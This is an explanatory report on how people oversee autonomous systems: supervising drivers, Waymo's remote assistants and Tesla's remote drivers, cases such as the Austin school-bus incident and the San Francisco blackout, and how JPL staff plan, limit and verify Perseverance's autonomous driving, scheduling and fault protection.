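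The case for learning is stronger on difficult ground. About 30 per cent of ENav's simulated trips over hard terrain failed, and on Mars people have to direct the rover through places its software can't handle. The mission has also lost whole drives and at least one scientific target because of slip. A learned estimate of slip could prevent some of these losses, even if it made no difference on an ordinary day. Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, expects AI tools to help rovers make drives of a kilometre or more with less work for their operators. On drives that long, the rover will more often reach ground that its planners have seen only from orbit, and they are least able to mark the sand there.

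## The people who still oversee self-driving cars

Someone in the driver's seat or connected over a mobile network can often stop a self-driving car that is about to make a mistake, whereas a command from Earth would reach a Mars rover too late. These people are supervising drivers, safety monitors, remote assistants and remote drivers. News reports often confuse the roles, even though a supervising driver's lapse can kill someone within seconds, while a remote assistant who fails to answer may only hold up traffic.

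### Four roles

A level 2 car, such as a privately owned Tesla running Full Self-Driving, has a supervising driver behind the wheel who can brake or steer at any moment. An alert driver needs a second or two to react to something unexpected, and at 100 kilometres an hour the car travels 28 to 56 metres in that time. A driver who has fallen asleep can't correct the software's mistakes.

A safety monitor works for the company and rides in a car that is meant to drive itself, usually because the company is still testing the car. A monitor in the driver's seat has the same controls as a supervising driver and reacts no faster. One in the passenger seat can do much less. The company does not yet trust the software to drive alone, so a monitor who stops watching removes the protection that justified testing on a public road.

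A remote assistant sits in an office and answers queries from the car's software or suggests a path, while the software keeps steering and braking. An answer takes seconds, which is too slow to prevent an imminent collision. If no answer comes, the car should carry on safely or stop. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of one of Aurora's driverless trucks pulling off the freeway. A wrong answer can be more dangerous than no answer, because the car may act on it.

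A remote driver controls the steering and speed directly. The video they see is always slightly out of date, and their commands take time to arrive. If each delay is a quarter of a second and the driver needs one second to react, a car travelling at 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour) moves almost 7 metres before it responds to a new obstacle. If the connection fails, the car has to stop by itself.

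### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo uses remote assistance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the practice, describe how a request works. Take a taxi that reaches roadworks where the cones stand so irregularly that they might close either lane:

1. The software judges the scene to be ambiguous and sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
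2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who has passed a certification test for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. They can also rewind the video.
4. The agent answers the question. In harder cases they can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.
5. The software compares the answer with its own sensor data and decides whether to use it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car puts off taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride into it, and goes once the road is clear.
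6. The agent returns to a pool and waits for the next request, which will probably come from a different car.

The software keeps driving throughout. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an agent answers.

Waymo says only that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". The median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, so most of the wait comes from a person looking at the scene and deciding how to answer. At 13 metres a second, a car travels about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and just over 3 in 250. It would travel 65 metres if the whole exchange took five seconds.

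Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. A more senior group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, the police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, for instance, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

Waymo also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can move it onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo told Markey that it had never used the tool outside training. When a car cannot continue, roadside staff drive it away.

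### What the staffing figures show

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the size of the operation as of 17 February 2026. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. The simplest ratio divides cars by agents:

$$\frac{3{,}000}{70} \approx 43$$

But parked and charging cars rarely need advice. The number of cars moving at once follows from the weekly mileage if one assumes an average speed, say 20 miles per hour. A week has 168 hours, so

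$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000}{20 \times 168} \approx 1{,}190 \text{ cars}$$

were moving at an average moment, or about 17 for each agent. If the average speed were 15 miles per hour, there would be about 23.

Neither ratio shows how often agents help. If all seventy agents worked every minute of their shifts, they could give each moving car about three and a half minutes of attention an hour. At 30 seconds per request, that would cover seven requests an hour, or about one every three miles. But the same seventy agents might spend most of their time waiting, and a car might then request help once in several hundred miles.

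With only one person for every 17 cars, it is very unlikely that people in offices secretly drive them. Futurism takes the ratio as support for Waymo's claim that the software is in control the vast majority of the time. That seems fair, but the software could be in control 97 per cent of the time and still need help every few miles.

### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026 Markey wrote to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced the results on 31 March. The full report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, has five main findings:

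- All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars.
- Only Waymo uses remote staff overseas.
- Only at Waymo does a substantial share of these staff not hold a US driver's licence.
- Network delays vary widely between companies, and no federal standard sets a limit.
- Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident involving a Waymo car and a school bus casts doubt on this.

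The companies' refusals to say how often their cars get remote help matter most, because the frequency would show how much the cars depend on it. Waymo told Markey that the raw number of requests isn't material, since the car resolves most of them on its own, and that publishing it would help competitors. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, and publishing both numbers would answer Waymo's first objection. May Mobility made a better objection, that companies don't measure remote help in a standard way, so their numbers could mislead anyone who compared them. A regulator could fix this by defining what counts as a session.

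Motional came closest to giving data. In 2022 about 90 per cent of its remote interactions involved getting past unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6 per cent. This suggests that its software got better at handling such obstacles, but the share doesn't measure the total number of remote interactions.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey objects that traffic rules differ between countries and that greater distance brings longer delays. Waymo answers that it trains these agents in local road rules and that only staff in the United States handle the most complex emergencies. The concern about rules seems stronger, since an agent may have to interpret a sign or signal that looks different in the Philippines, while an extra tenth of a second of network delay makes little difference to an answer that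 takes seconds.

Delay matters far more for remote driving than for remote assistance. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable figure for remote assistance. The companies reported average one-way delays ranging from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Tesla, the only one of the seven that lets remote staff drive its cars, gave no figure. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate.

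### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving east on a wide street in Austin, Texas. A school bus on the other side of the road had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to wait. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened.

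A self-driving Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop at a school bus. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered. There was no crash. Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier over its handling of school buses, and the National Transportation Safety Board is still investigating the cause of the incident.

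The companies say a car can reject bad advice, and this is most convincing when the advice is about which path to take. If an agent proposes driving through a gap and the lidar detects a cyclist in it, the software has good evidence against the proposal. In Austin, the agent instead answered a factual question. The software had asked because its own evidence was inconclusive, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. A check against traffic law may not help either, because driving past a bus is legal if the bus isn't loading.

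How far to trust such an answer is partly a matter of probability. Suppose the software puts the chance that the bus is loading at 90 per cent, and assumes that agents answer correctly 99 per cent of the time. (Both numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs an answer.) After a "No", the chance becomes

$$P(\text{loading} \mid \text{No}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.08$$

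The answer has reduced a strong suspicion to an 8 per cent chance. That is still far too high when the danger is to children crossing the road and waiting would take perhaps a minute. A careful design would keep the car stopped until the bus left, or ask a second agent.

Markey's office wonders whether the agent lacked a US licence or received outdated pictures. The agent worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain this error. Network delay probably does not explain it either, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The agent apparently had a good connection and gave the wrong answer.

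### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights were out across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that the outages affected 130,000 customers at one point and that Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of rides.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a human agent first, a precaution from the service's early days. Waymo says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

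According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), which gives the city's side in its account of a hearing on 2 March 2026, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

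A simple model shows how this can happen with a staff that is normally large enough. If requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and each of $c$ agents can handle $\mu$ requests a minute, then once $\lambda$ exceeds $c\mu$ the backlog after $t$ minutes is

$$Q = (\lambda - c\mu)\,t$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 agents can each handle two requests a minute, for a total of 140. There is hardly any queue at 100 requests a minute, but at 170 the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait about 13 minutes. In practice, cars would resolve some of the requests themselves.

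When cars request help for unrelated reasons, the requests are spread over the day, so a company can staff for the average. But a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Waymo's main response was to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they cross junctions with less delay when the traffic lights are out. This probably helps more than hiring agents for a rare emergency, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had thought prudent.

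Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue of requests for remote help may have made things worse. He notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent may need to free a particular car first, which is difficult if the system handles each request independently. He adds that if the blackout had taken down the mobile networks, the cars could have received no remote help.

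An earthquake could cause both problems at once. Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators would be derelict if they did not now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when the company would be able to respond faster.

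### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's remote staff first try giving the car advice, changing its destination, restarting its systems or nudging it a short way forwards or backwards. If all of this fails, they may drive it. Tesla told Markey in a letter dated 26 March 2026 that an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla allows remote driving so that staff can move a badly placed car at once, instead of leaving it there until someone arrives.

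UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* repeats Electrek's count of Tesla-reported collisions that happened after a remote takeover. 金融界's *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tesla's filings, gives the speed of the Houston collision.

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
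| January 2026 | Austin | A barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

In the first case, the monitor in the car could not get it to move and asked for help. The remote operator then accelerated, turned left and drove into the fence. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says the first two cars both had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers when they crashed. The pseudonymous newsletter post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) still gave the total as five on 24 November 2026.

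Five slow collisions are not many, and remote operators take over in awkward places where a bump is more likely. Tesla does not disclose the number of takeovers, so the collision rate is unknown. Tesla describes a "safety envelope" that limits the remote driver's speed and acceleration and checks the connection, but in these cases it did not stop the car from hitting a fixed object. The speed limit still helps, because the energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so at 10 miles per hour it is one ninth of what it would be at 30.

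Remote help has become more important to Tesla as it has removed people from the cars. Its taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them by August 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* cites Tesla's own figure of 3.1 million miles driven without a monitor between 22 January and 18 October 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the service still had a safety driver at the wheel.

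Tesla's Model Y taxis in Dallas have operated around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat since 11 November, as Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports. Tesla also gives public rides in Austin and Dallas in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). If a Cybercab gets stuck, nobody on board can drive it, so the software, a remote operator or a crew sent to the scene must free it.

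### Why supervising drivers stop watching

Tesla's private customers still have to watch the road, but people pay less attention to a machine that nearly always works. Researchers call this automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers worked at a simplified flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Those whose system was consistently reliable missed more of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability.

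Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the software. If the software makes $e$ dangerous errors per mile and the driver misses a fraction $m$ of them, the rate of uncorrected errors is

$$u = e \times m$$

If self-driving software makes one dangerous error every 100 miles and the driver misses one error in a hundred, one error goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. If the software improves to one error every 1,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors stays the same. A company that reports only the improvement in its software leaves out how often drivers miss its errors.

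The best-known death linked to complacency happened on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but it kept changing its classification of her and did not brake in time. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software drove, and relied on the safety monitor, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. Federal investigators concluded in 2019 that her distraction was the probable cause, and they also faulted Uber for supervising its monitors poorly and doing too little about complacency. An ordinary owner on the way home has less reason to stay alert than Vasquez, whose only job in the car was to watch.

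More recent evidence comes mostly from individual cases. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was on. In July a video showed a driver in British Columbia apparently asleep at about 100 kilometres an hour, with two children in the car. A US congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers. Such videos prove that some drivers fall asleep, but nobody can calculate from them how often it happens, because people don't film attentive drivers.

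Tesla tries to prevent this with a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. According to its owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. The driver in British Columbia was wearing large sunglasses. Even a perfect camera could only detect where a driver was looking, and a person can stare at the road while thinking about something else. When Elon Musk was asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using the system, he said that it depended on the surrounding traffic, although nearly every US state bans texting while driving.

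### Is a car that asks for help autonomous?

A robotaxi has no supervising driver to become complacent, but critics say that its remote assistants undermine the claim that it drives itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous car performs the whole dynamic driving task itself.
2. Recognising signals, such as a red light or the flashing lights of a school bus, is part of that task.
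3. When a car asks a remote person about such a signal and acts on the answer, the person performs that part of the task.
4. A car that asks for this kind of help therefore does not perform the whole task itself.
5. So it is not autonomous.

The second premise follows from SAE International's definition of the task. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which Koopman defends in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. Waymo calls an agent's answer just one additional input to the software. Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal of a modern car is also just one input to a computer, yet the person pressing it is a driver. He thinks an agent who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is doing some of the driving. He suggests the cars could count as level 2 for the few tens of seconds a request lasts, and as level 4 again afterwards.

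Waymo rejects the third premise. It argues that its agents give advice and the software decides whether to use it, so the software performs the driving task at all times. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the AVSC's best practice, which separates remote assistance from remote driving. The audit is good evidence that agents do not steer the cars, but it cannot settle whether answering a question is part of driving, because it applied a definition that the industry wrote.

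The school-bus case supports Koopman on the third premise, because the only thing that mattered at that moment was whether the bus was loading, and the agent decided that. His level 2 label fits less well. A level 2 driver must watch the whole road and correct mistakes without being asked, while a Waymo agent answers one question and leaves the software to brake if a child runs out.

Smith proposes a better test, based on what the car does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it is level 4. If it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it is arguably level 3. By this test, many of the cars in the San Francisco blackout were at level 3. SAE International's current definition is more lenient about stopping in the lane, and Smith has argued for years that it should set a stricter minimum.

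Others accept that people help the cars but deny that this matters much. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) compares a remote agent to the dispatcher a taxi driver radios when unsure what to do, and says nobody takes such a call to mean that the driver can't drive. He argues that a car that detects when a situation exceeds its competence is better designed than one that freezes or guesses, and that waiting for software that never needs help would mean waiting forever. But he criticises the industry for keeping remote help in the background, and thinks that using staff abroad makes oversight harder.

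Miller's comparison works well for a blocked road or a confusing set of cones, where a human driver might also want advice, but badly for a school bus with its lights flashing. A driver who had to ask someone whether the lights were on would be unfit to drive. The argument against autonomy is therefore strongest for cars that often ask about things any competent driver can see. Waymo's figures do not separate these questions from the rest. Koopman assumes robotaxis will keep having human helpers, and thinks regulators should ask whether the car and its helpers are acceptably safe together.

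## The people who still direct and check a Mars rover

A remote assistant can answer a Waymo car within seconds, but Perseverance's operators can usually send the rover commands at most once per sol. Verma, Hartman and colleagues (2022), in *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations*, attribute this to the delay in communicating with Mars. The operators learn how a drive went only after it is over, so they decide in advance what the rover will do and when it must stop, then check afterwards what it did.

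### One day of planning

The team on shift prepares commands for the next sol, but it works from longer plans. Schnadt (2022) describes a campaign plan that sets scientific goals for about a month, and a second stage that turns those goals into tasks for the next five to seven sols.

The day starts with an analyst checking data from Mars to see whether a fault ended the last drive early, whether all the wheels are on the ground, and whether the pictures show a hazard near or under the rover. The analyst then declares driving "go" or "no-go". The radio link is too slow to send everything in time, so fault reports and pictures of the surroundings come first, and details of the paths AutoNav considered may arrive after the next plan is due. Rankin and colleagues report only one "no-go" in the 2022 dash to the delta, after the software fault on sol 390.

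A kickoff meeting follows. By then the team knows whether the sol will involve drilling or taking pictures, according to Mars Daily's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC*, but it may still have to pick the exact targets. The scientists choose the targets, and the rover planners advise on whether the rover can reach them and how many sols that would take.

The rover planners then draw the drive on a 3D model of the ground. They usually choose the path for up to the first 30 metres themselves, because the latest pictures show that ground well. Beyond that, they set waypoints and keep-out zones and let AutoNav choose the path. Their software converts the drawing into commands, using blocks that experts have reviewed. On earlier missions, the planners had to write and maintain the commands directly.

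The planners also have to fit the drive into the Martian day. The motors must be warm, the Sun must be high enough to stay out of the cameras' view, and the rover generally has to stand still while it communicates. During the rapid drive to the delta, these constraints left at most four and a quarter hours for driving in one sol.

Next, the planners simulate the drive, and software checks the commands against the mission's rules. The team locks the plan and reviews it once more. According to Kivrak's account of the planning day, the team finishes about six hours after it starts. Other staff then send the commands, and the rover carries them out alone.

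Before the rover landed, Pyrzak, Abarca and colleagues (2020), in *Mars 2020*, gave five hours as the goal for the length of a planning day. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, reported an average of 6.5 hours in January 2025. A shorter planning day lets the team respond to new data more often. Faults on Earth can also keep the rover from driving for a sol. On sol 381, Perseverance did not move because a simulation tool had failed and the team never sent the drive.

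### Planning for ground nobody has seen

The team plans five days a week, so Friday's plan typically covers three sols. Only the first sol starts from a position that people have seen in pictures, so the planners write one long route divided into legs. The rover stores the number of the leg it has reached, and the next sol's commands resume from there.

The same technique helps when data from Mars arrive too late for the day shift on Earth. The rover could drive only every other sol if the team waited for the data. Instead, the team can resend the old route with more waypoints at the end, without knowing how far the rover has got. Perseverance covered 699.9 metres this way on sols 407 to 409.

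Such drives become harder to plan as the rover's estimate of its position gets worse. Visual odometry is accurate to about 1 or 2 per cent of the distance driven, so the rover's software enlarges each keep-out zone as it goes. In a simple version of the rule, the zone's radius is

$$R = R_0 + \varepsilon d$$

where $R_0$ is the radius that the planners drew, $d$ is the distance since people last confirmed the position, and $\varepsilon$ is the error per metre. With an error of 2 per cent, each zone grows by 9.4 metres over a 470-metre drive. Two zones on either side of a gap would close it completely if it were less than about 19 metres wide.

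Something like this stopped Perseverance between two craters on sol 385. Rankin and colleagues report that the planners had expected it but sent the drive anyway, because the worst likely result was that the rover would stop and wait for new pictures.

### Driving, arm work and drilling

Perseverance does much more for itself when driving than when using its arm or drill.

| Task | What people decide | What is left to the rover |
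|---|---|---|
| Driving | Destination, waypoints, keep-out zones, limits | The path between waypoints |
| Placing an instrument | The target and the arm's movements | Detecting contact and making small corrections |
| Drilling and storing a core | The rock, drill bit, tube and settings | Running a prepared sequence and stopping if there is a fault |
| Scheduling | Which activities to include and when they may run | Exact start times, and whether optional activities fit |

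The arm is two metres long and has five motorised joints. Planners work out its movements on a 3D model made from camera images, but small errors in the model matter when an instrument has to stop just above a rock. The arm can first touch the rock with a contact sensor and then place a camera relative to that point. Touching the rock around a drill hole would disturb the loose powder that scientists want to examine, so the team can instead take a picture from further away on one sol and use it to place the camera more exactly on the next. PIXL, an X-ray instrument on the arm, makes some corrections automatically. It projects a grid of laser points to measure its distance from the rock, and its movable mount compensates for drift as the temperature changes.

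Drilling is highly automated, but the rover makes few choices. A single activity can take hundreds or thousands of commands. Engineers have tested nearly all of them over several years and stored them on the rover. Operators change only a few values each time, such as the hardness of the rock or which tube to use.

The rover can complete every automated sampling step and still end up with an empty tube, as it did on its first attempt to collect a core, on sol 164. The leading explanation is that the rock crumbled in a way that engineers had never seen in tests on Earth. For the next attempt, the team spread the work over sols 189 to 195 so that people could confirm there was a core in the tube before the rover sealed it. The rover then took a second core from the same rock without waiting for anyone to check.

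The difference from driving is probably due largely to how easily the rover can undo a mistake. A rover that takes a poor path can usually stop and try another, but it can't reuse a sealed tube, and Perseverance carries only 43. Choosing the rock is also the main scientific decision of the mission, so the team would have reason to keep making that choice even if the drilling were perfectly reliable.

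### What the onboard planner may change

Before its onboard planner came into use, Perseverance followed a fixed timetable that wasted time. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which scientific observations start at 11:54 and a drive at 13:12. The timetable leaves extra time in case the observations run long, so if they take the expected 53 minutes, the rover sits idle for about 25 minutes.

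The onboard planner works from rules instead of fixed times. In the new version of this plan, the observations may take place between 11:30 and 13:30, and the drive must start after they finish, with the motors already warm. If the observations finish early, the drive can start early too.

The planner revises the schedule when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails, or when one ends earlier or later than expected. It places activities one at a time and never moves one it has already placed. This method can miss a better schedule, but it saves computing time on a slow processor that also runs everything else. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, report an average of about 16 rounds of scheduling per sol. Each should take less than 30 seconds.

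JPL gave the planner these abilities gradually. At first it could move activities and let them shrink or grow, but it had to keep them in order. Later it could also reorder some of them, extend drives, and add optional activities when there was enough time and power. It cannot invent an activity or change what one contains. In a slide presentation, Waldram promised the scientists that they would still control what each activity contained and when it was allowed to happen.

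*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) counts 384 plans covering 656 sols up to 25 September 2025. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96 per cent of the optional activities ran successfully, which added about 7.7 per cent to the rover's other activities. One optional film of dust devils started two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them. These figures come from the planner's own developers, and an extra activity isn't necessarily valuable, but they are good evidence that the old schedules wasted time and power.

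People found a use for such software before they accepted it. According to JPL slides, engineers proposed an onboard scheduler in 2007, together with the target-picking software AEGIS, but only AEGIS won approval. Connell and colleagues say that earning trust in the new planner was often harder than developing it. By early 2025, the planner and the new procedures around it accounted for 25 of the mission's 159 incident reports since the system's launch, and none had made the team go back to fixed times.

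### What makes the rover stop

The rover's fault protection software detects trouble and puts the rover into a safe state. Perseverance ends a drive if ENav finds no safe path, if a motor fails, or if wheel slip or the angle of the suspension exceeds a limit the team has set. If its computer restarts unexpectedly, the rover goes into a standby mode and attempts only basic activities until people have found the cause.

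Limits that are too strict waste sols. Early in the mission, one test of the sample-handling system stopped because a temperature limit was too strict. Cleaning the drill later took four tries. A temperature limit ended the first, and a known timing conflict in the motor controller ended the next two.

Stopping is usually safe for a rover, but Perseverance once had to drive away by a deadline. After it lowered the helicopter Ingenuity to the ground, Ingenuity needed sunlight on its solar panel within 26 hours to survive the cold night. The rover was standing over it and had to move five metres. Verma and colleagues describe how the planners switched off some checks on the rover's heading and suspension, since a false alarm was more likely than a real hazard on such flat ground. The planners also let the rover clear certain faults by itself and try again, but not faults such as a broken mechanism,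 because they were willing to risk the helicopter but not the rover.

### Purgatory Dune

When a rover stops too late, people have much more to do. On 26 April 2005, its 446th Martian day, the rover Opportunity drove into a ripple of soft sand a third of a metre high and 2.5 metres wide. JPL's *Looking Back at Purgatory Dune* reports that the rover's wheels dug in more than 10 centimetres.

Before trying to drive Opportunity out, engineers, scientists and the project manager mixed sand, clay and diatomaceous earth, a powder of microscopic shells, to imitate the Martian soil. They built dunes from the mixture in an indoor sandbox at JPL and tested a copy of the rover there (Rayl, 2005). Meanwhile, Opportunity took pictures and studied the atmosphere. The team first tried to drive it out on 13 May, turning its wheels only about two and a half times, according to Mars Daily. They wanted to see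 the result before trying more.

The rover came free on 4 June. JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Rolls Free on Mars* says that its wheels had turned far enough to cover 192 metres before it gained enough grip to move one. That is a slip of

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{192} \approx 99.5\%$$

The escape took 38 sols, from sol 446 to sol 484, according to Bell's *Purgatory Track (right)*. No software on the rover could have planned it, because the engineers could learn how the sand behaved only by experimenting on Earth and testing each step on Mars.

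Afterwards the drivers had Opportunity stop about every five metres to measure its slip, as rover driver Maxwell explains in SpaceRef (2006). A few months later, on sol 603, the team planned a 45-metre drive with a slip limit of 40 per cent. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) reports that the rover measured 44.5 per cent slip after the first five metres and stopped. Two sols later it drove back to firmer ground.

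Such limits can stop a rover from digging itself deeper into sand, but not from driving into it. In 2006 Opportunity partly buried its wheels in another ripple, named Jammerbugt, and ended the drive on its own when it was making no progress, as The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* recounts. JPL's *Peering at Pesky Jammerbugt* says the rover needed eight sols to get out. Stopping early probably explains part of the improvement on 38 sols, but the team also had practice by then, and the sand may have been easier to leave.

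Purgatory still influenced how people drove Perseverance 16 years later. When the rover first entered the sandy region of Séítah, the team had it build height maps but didn't let AutoNav choose a path from them, because engineers wanted to study the maps before trusting the software among ripples.

### Checking the driving software

NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2, sort software into classes from A to F. Class A covers software for spacecraft that carry people, and class B covers software for those that don't, including the software that operates a rover. For class B, engineers must link each requirement to a test, review one another's work, analyse the code with automated tools and control every change. NASA also has an independent group examine the software of its most expensive missions.

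Chien lists the checks that JPL used for Perseverance's software, including the onboard planner. These included design reviews, coding rules and line-by-line walkthroughs. Some tools searched the code for errors without running it, others looked for memory errors while it ran, and another measured how much of the code the tests had exercised. Engineers also proved that the scheduling routine always finishes by showing that each part of the calculation has a limited amount of input. They could prove this because people had written the procedure step by step.

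These checks cannot show that ENav will drive well on Mars, because code can meet every requirement while the requirements leave out something about the terrain. JPL therefore also tested the driving software in simulators and on test rovers. Perseverance's full-size twin on Earth, OPTIMISM, drives in an outdoor test area called the Mars Yard. JPL did not expect the first complete twin, with working wheels, arm and sampling system, until about 250 Martian days after landing. Verma and colleagues say that good simulators, available unusually early, greatly reduced the number of problems engineers found when they began driving tests on the twin.

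Tyler Del Sesto, who worked on AutoNav for seven years, used to think that some of the obstacle courses for OPTIMISM were too extreme. He told JPL that he changed his mind after Perseverance crossed the boulder field at Snowdrift Peak, which was denser than any it had encountered before. Extreme tests are useful because engineers choose them before they know what terrain the rover will have to cross.

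The software then had to pass trials on Mars. Verma and colleagues explain that a fault in hazard avoidance could pose "irreversible risk to the rover", so the team ran nine driving trials in stages:

- In three trials of visual odometry and two of mapping, the rover at first calculated results without using them.
- Two trials covered a mode in which people choose the path and the rover stops if it detects a hazard. In the first, engineers set the limits so low that harmless small rocks counted as obstacles.
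- In two trials of AutoNav, the rover first drove across ground with no hazards, and then to a waypoint behind a large rock. Engineers tightened the suspension limits so that it would stop at once if a front wheel began to climb the rock.

AutoNav became available for normal use around sol 129. The two successful trials were meant to check whether the software behaved on Mars as it had on Earth, and a few carefully chosen tests can be enough for that. Two trials are too few to give a reliable estimate of how often it would fail.

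JPL tested the onboard planner in a similar way. In its first trial on Mars, the planner controlled the rover for about half an hour and scheduled only dummy activities that moved nothing. It later took over for a whole sol. Before that, engineers had planned formal Monte Carlo testing, which runs a simulation many times with randomly varied conditions. They dropped it because they already had real plans and measurements from about 500 sols, though Reich and Chien say such testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing. The decision was reasonable for ordinary sols, but real plans are a weaker substitute for testing rare combinations of faults, which the mission may never have met. For those, the team had to rely on tests aimed at particular functions.

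### Losing the mission

Once a rover is on Mars, nobody is near enough for it to hurt. The main danger is that NASA loses a machine it can't replace and all the science that the machine would still have done. This makes reliability very important, but it also makes it hard to demonstrate with statistics. If each of $N$ drives has an independent probability $p$ of ending the mission, the chance of losing the rover is

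$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose a mission needs 500 drives and NASA accepts a 1 per cent chance of losing the rover over the course of them. Then $p$, the chance of losing it on any one drive, can be no more than about one in 50,000. Completing 500 drives without a loss would not prove that the software was this safe, because a rover with a 0.6 per cent risk per drive, 300 times the limit, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of surviving them all.

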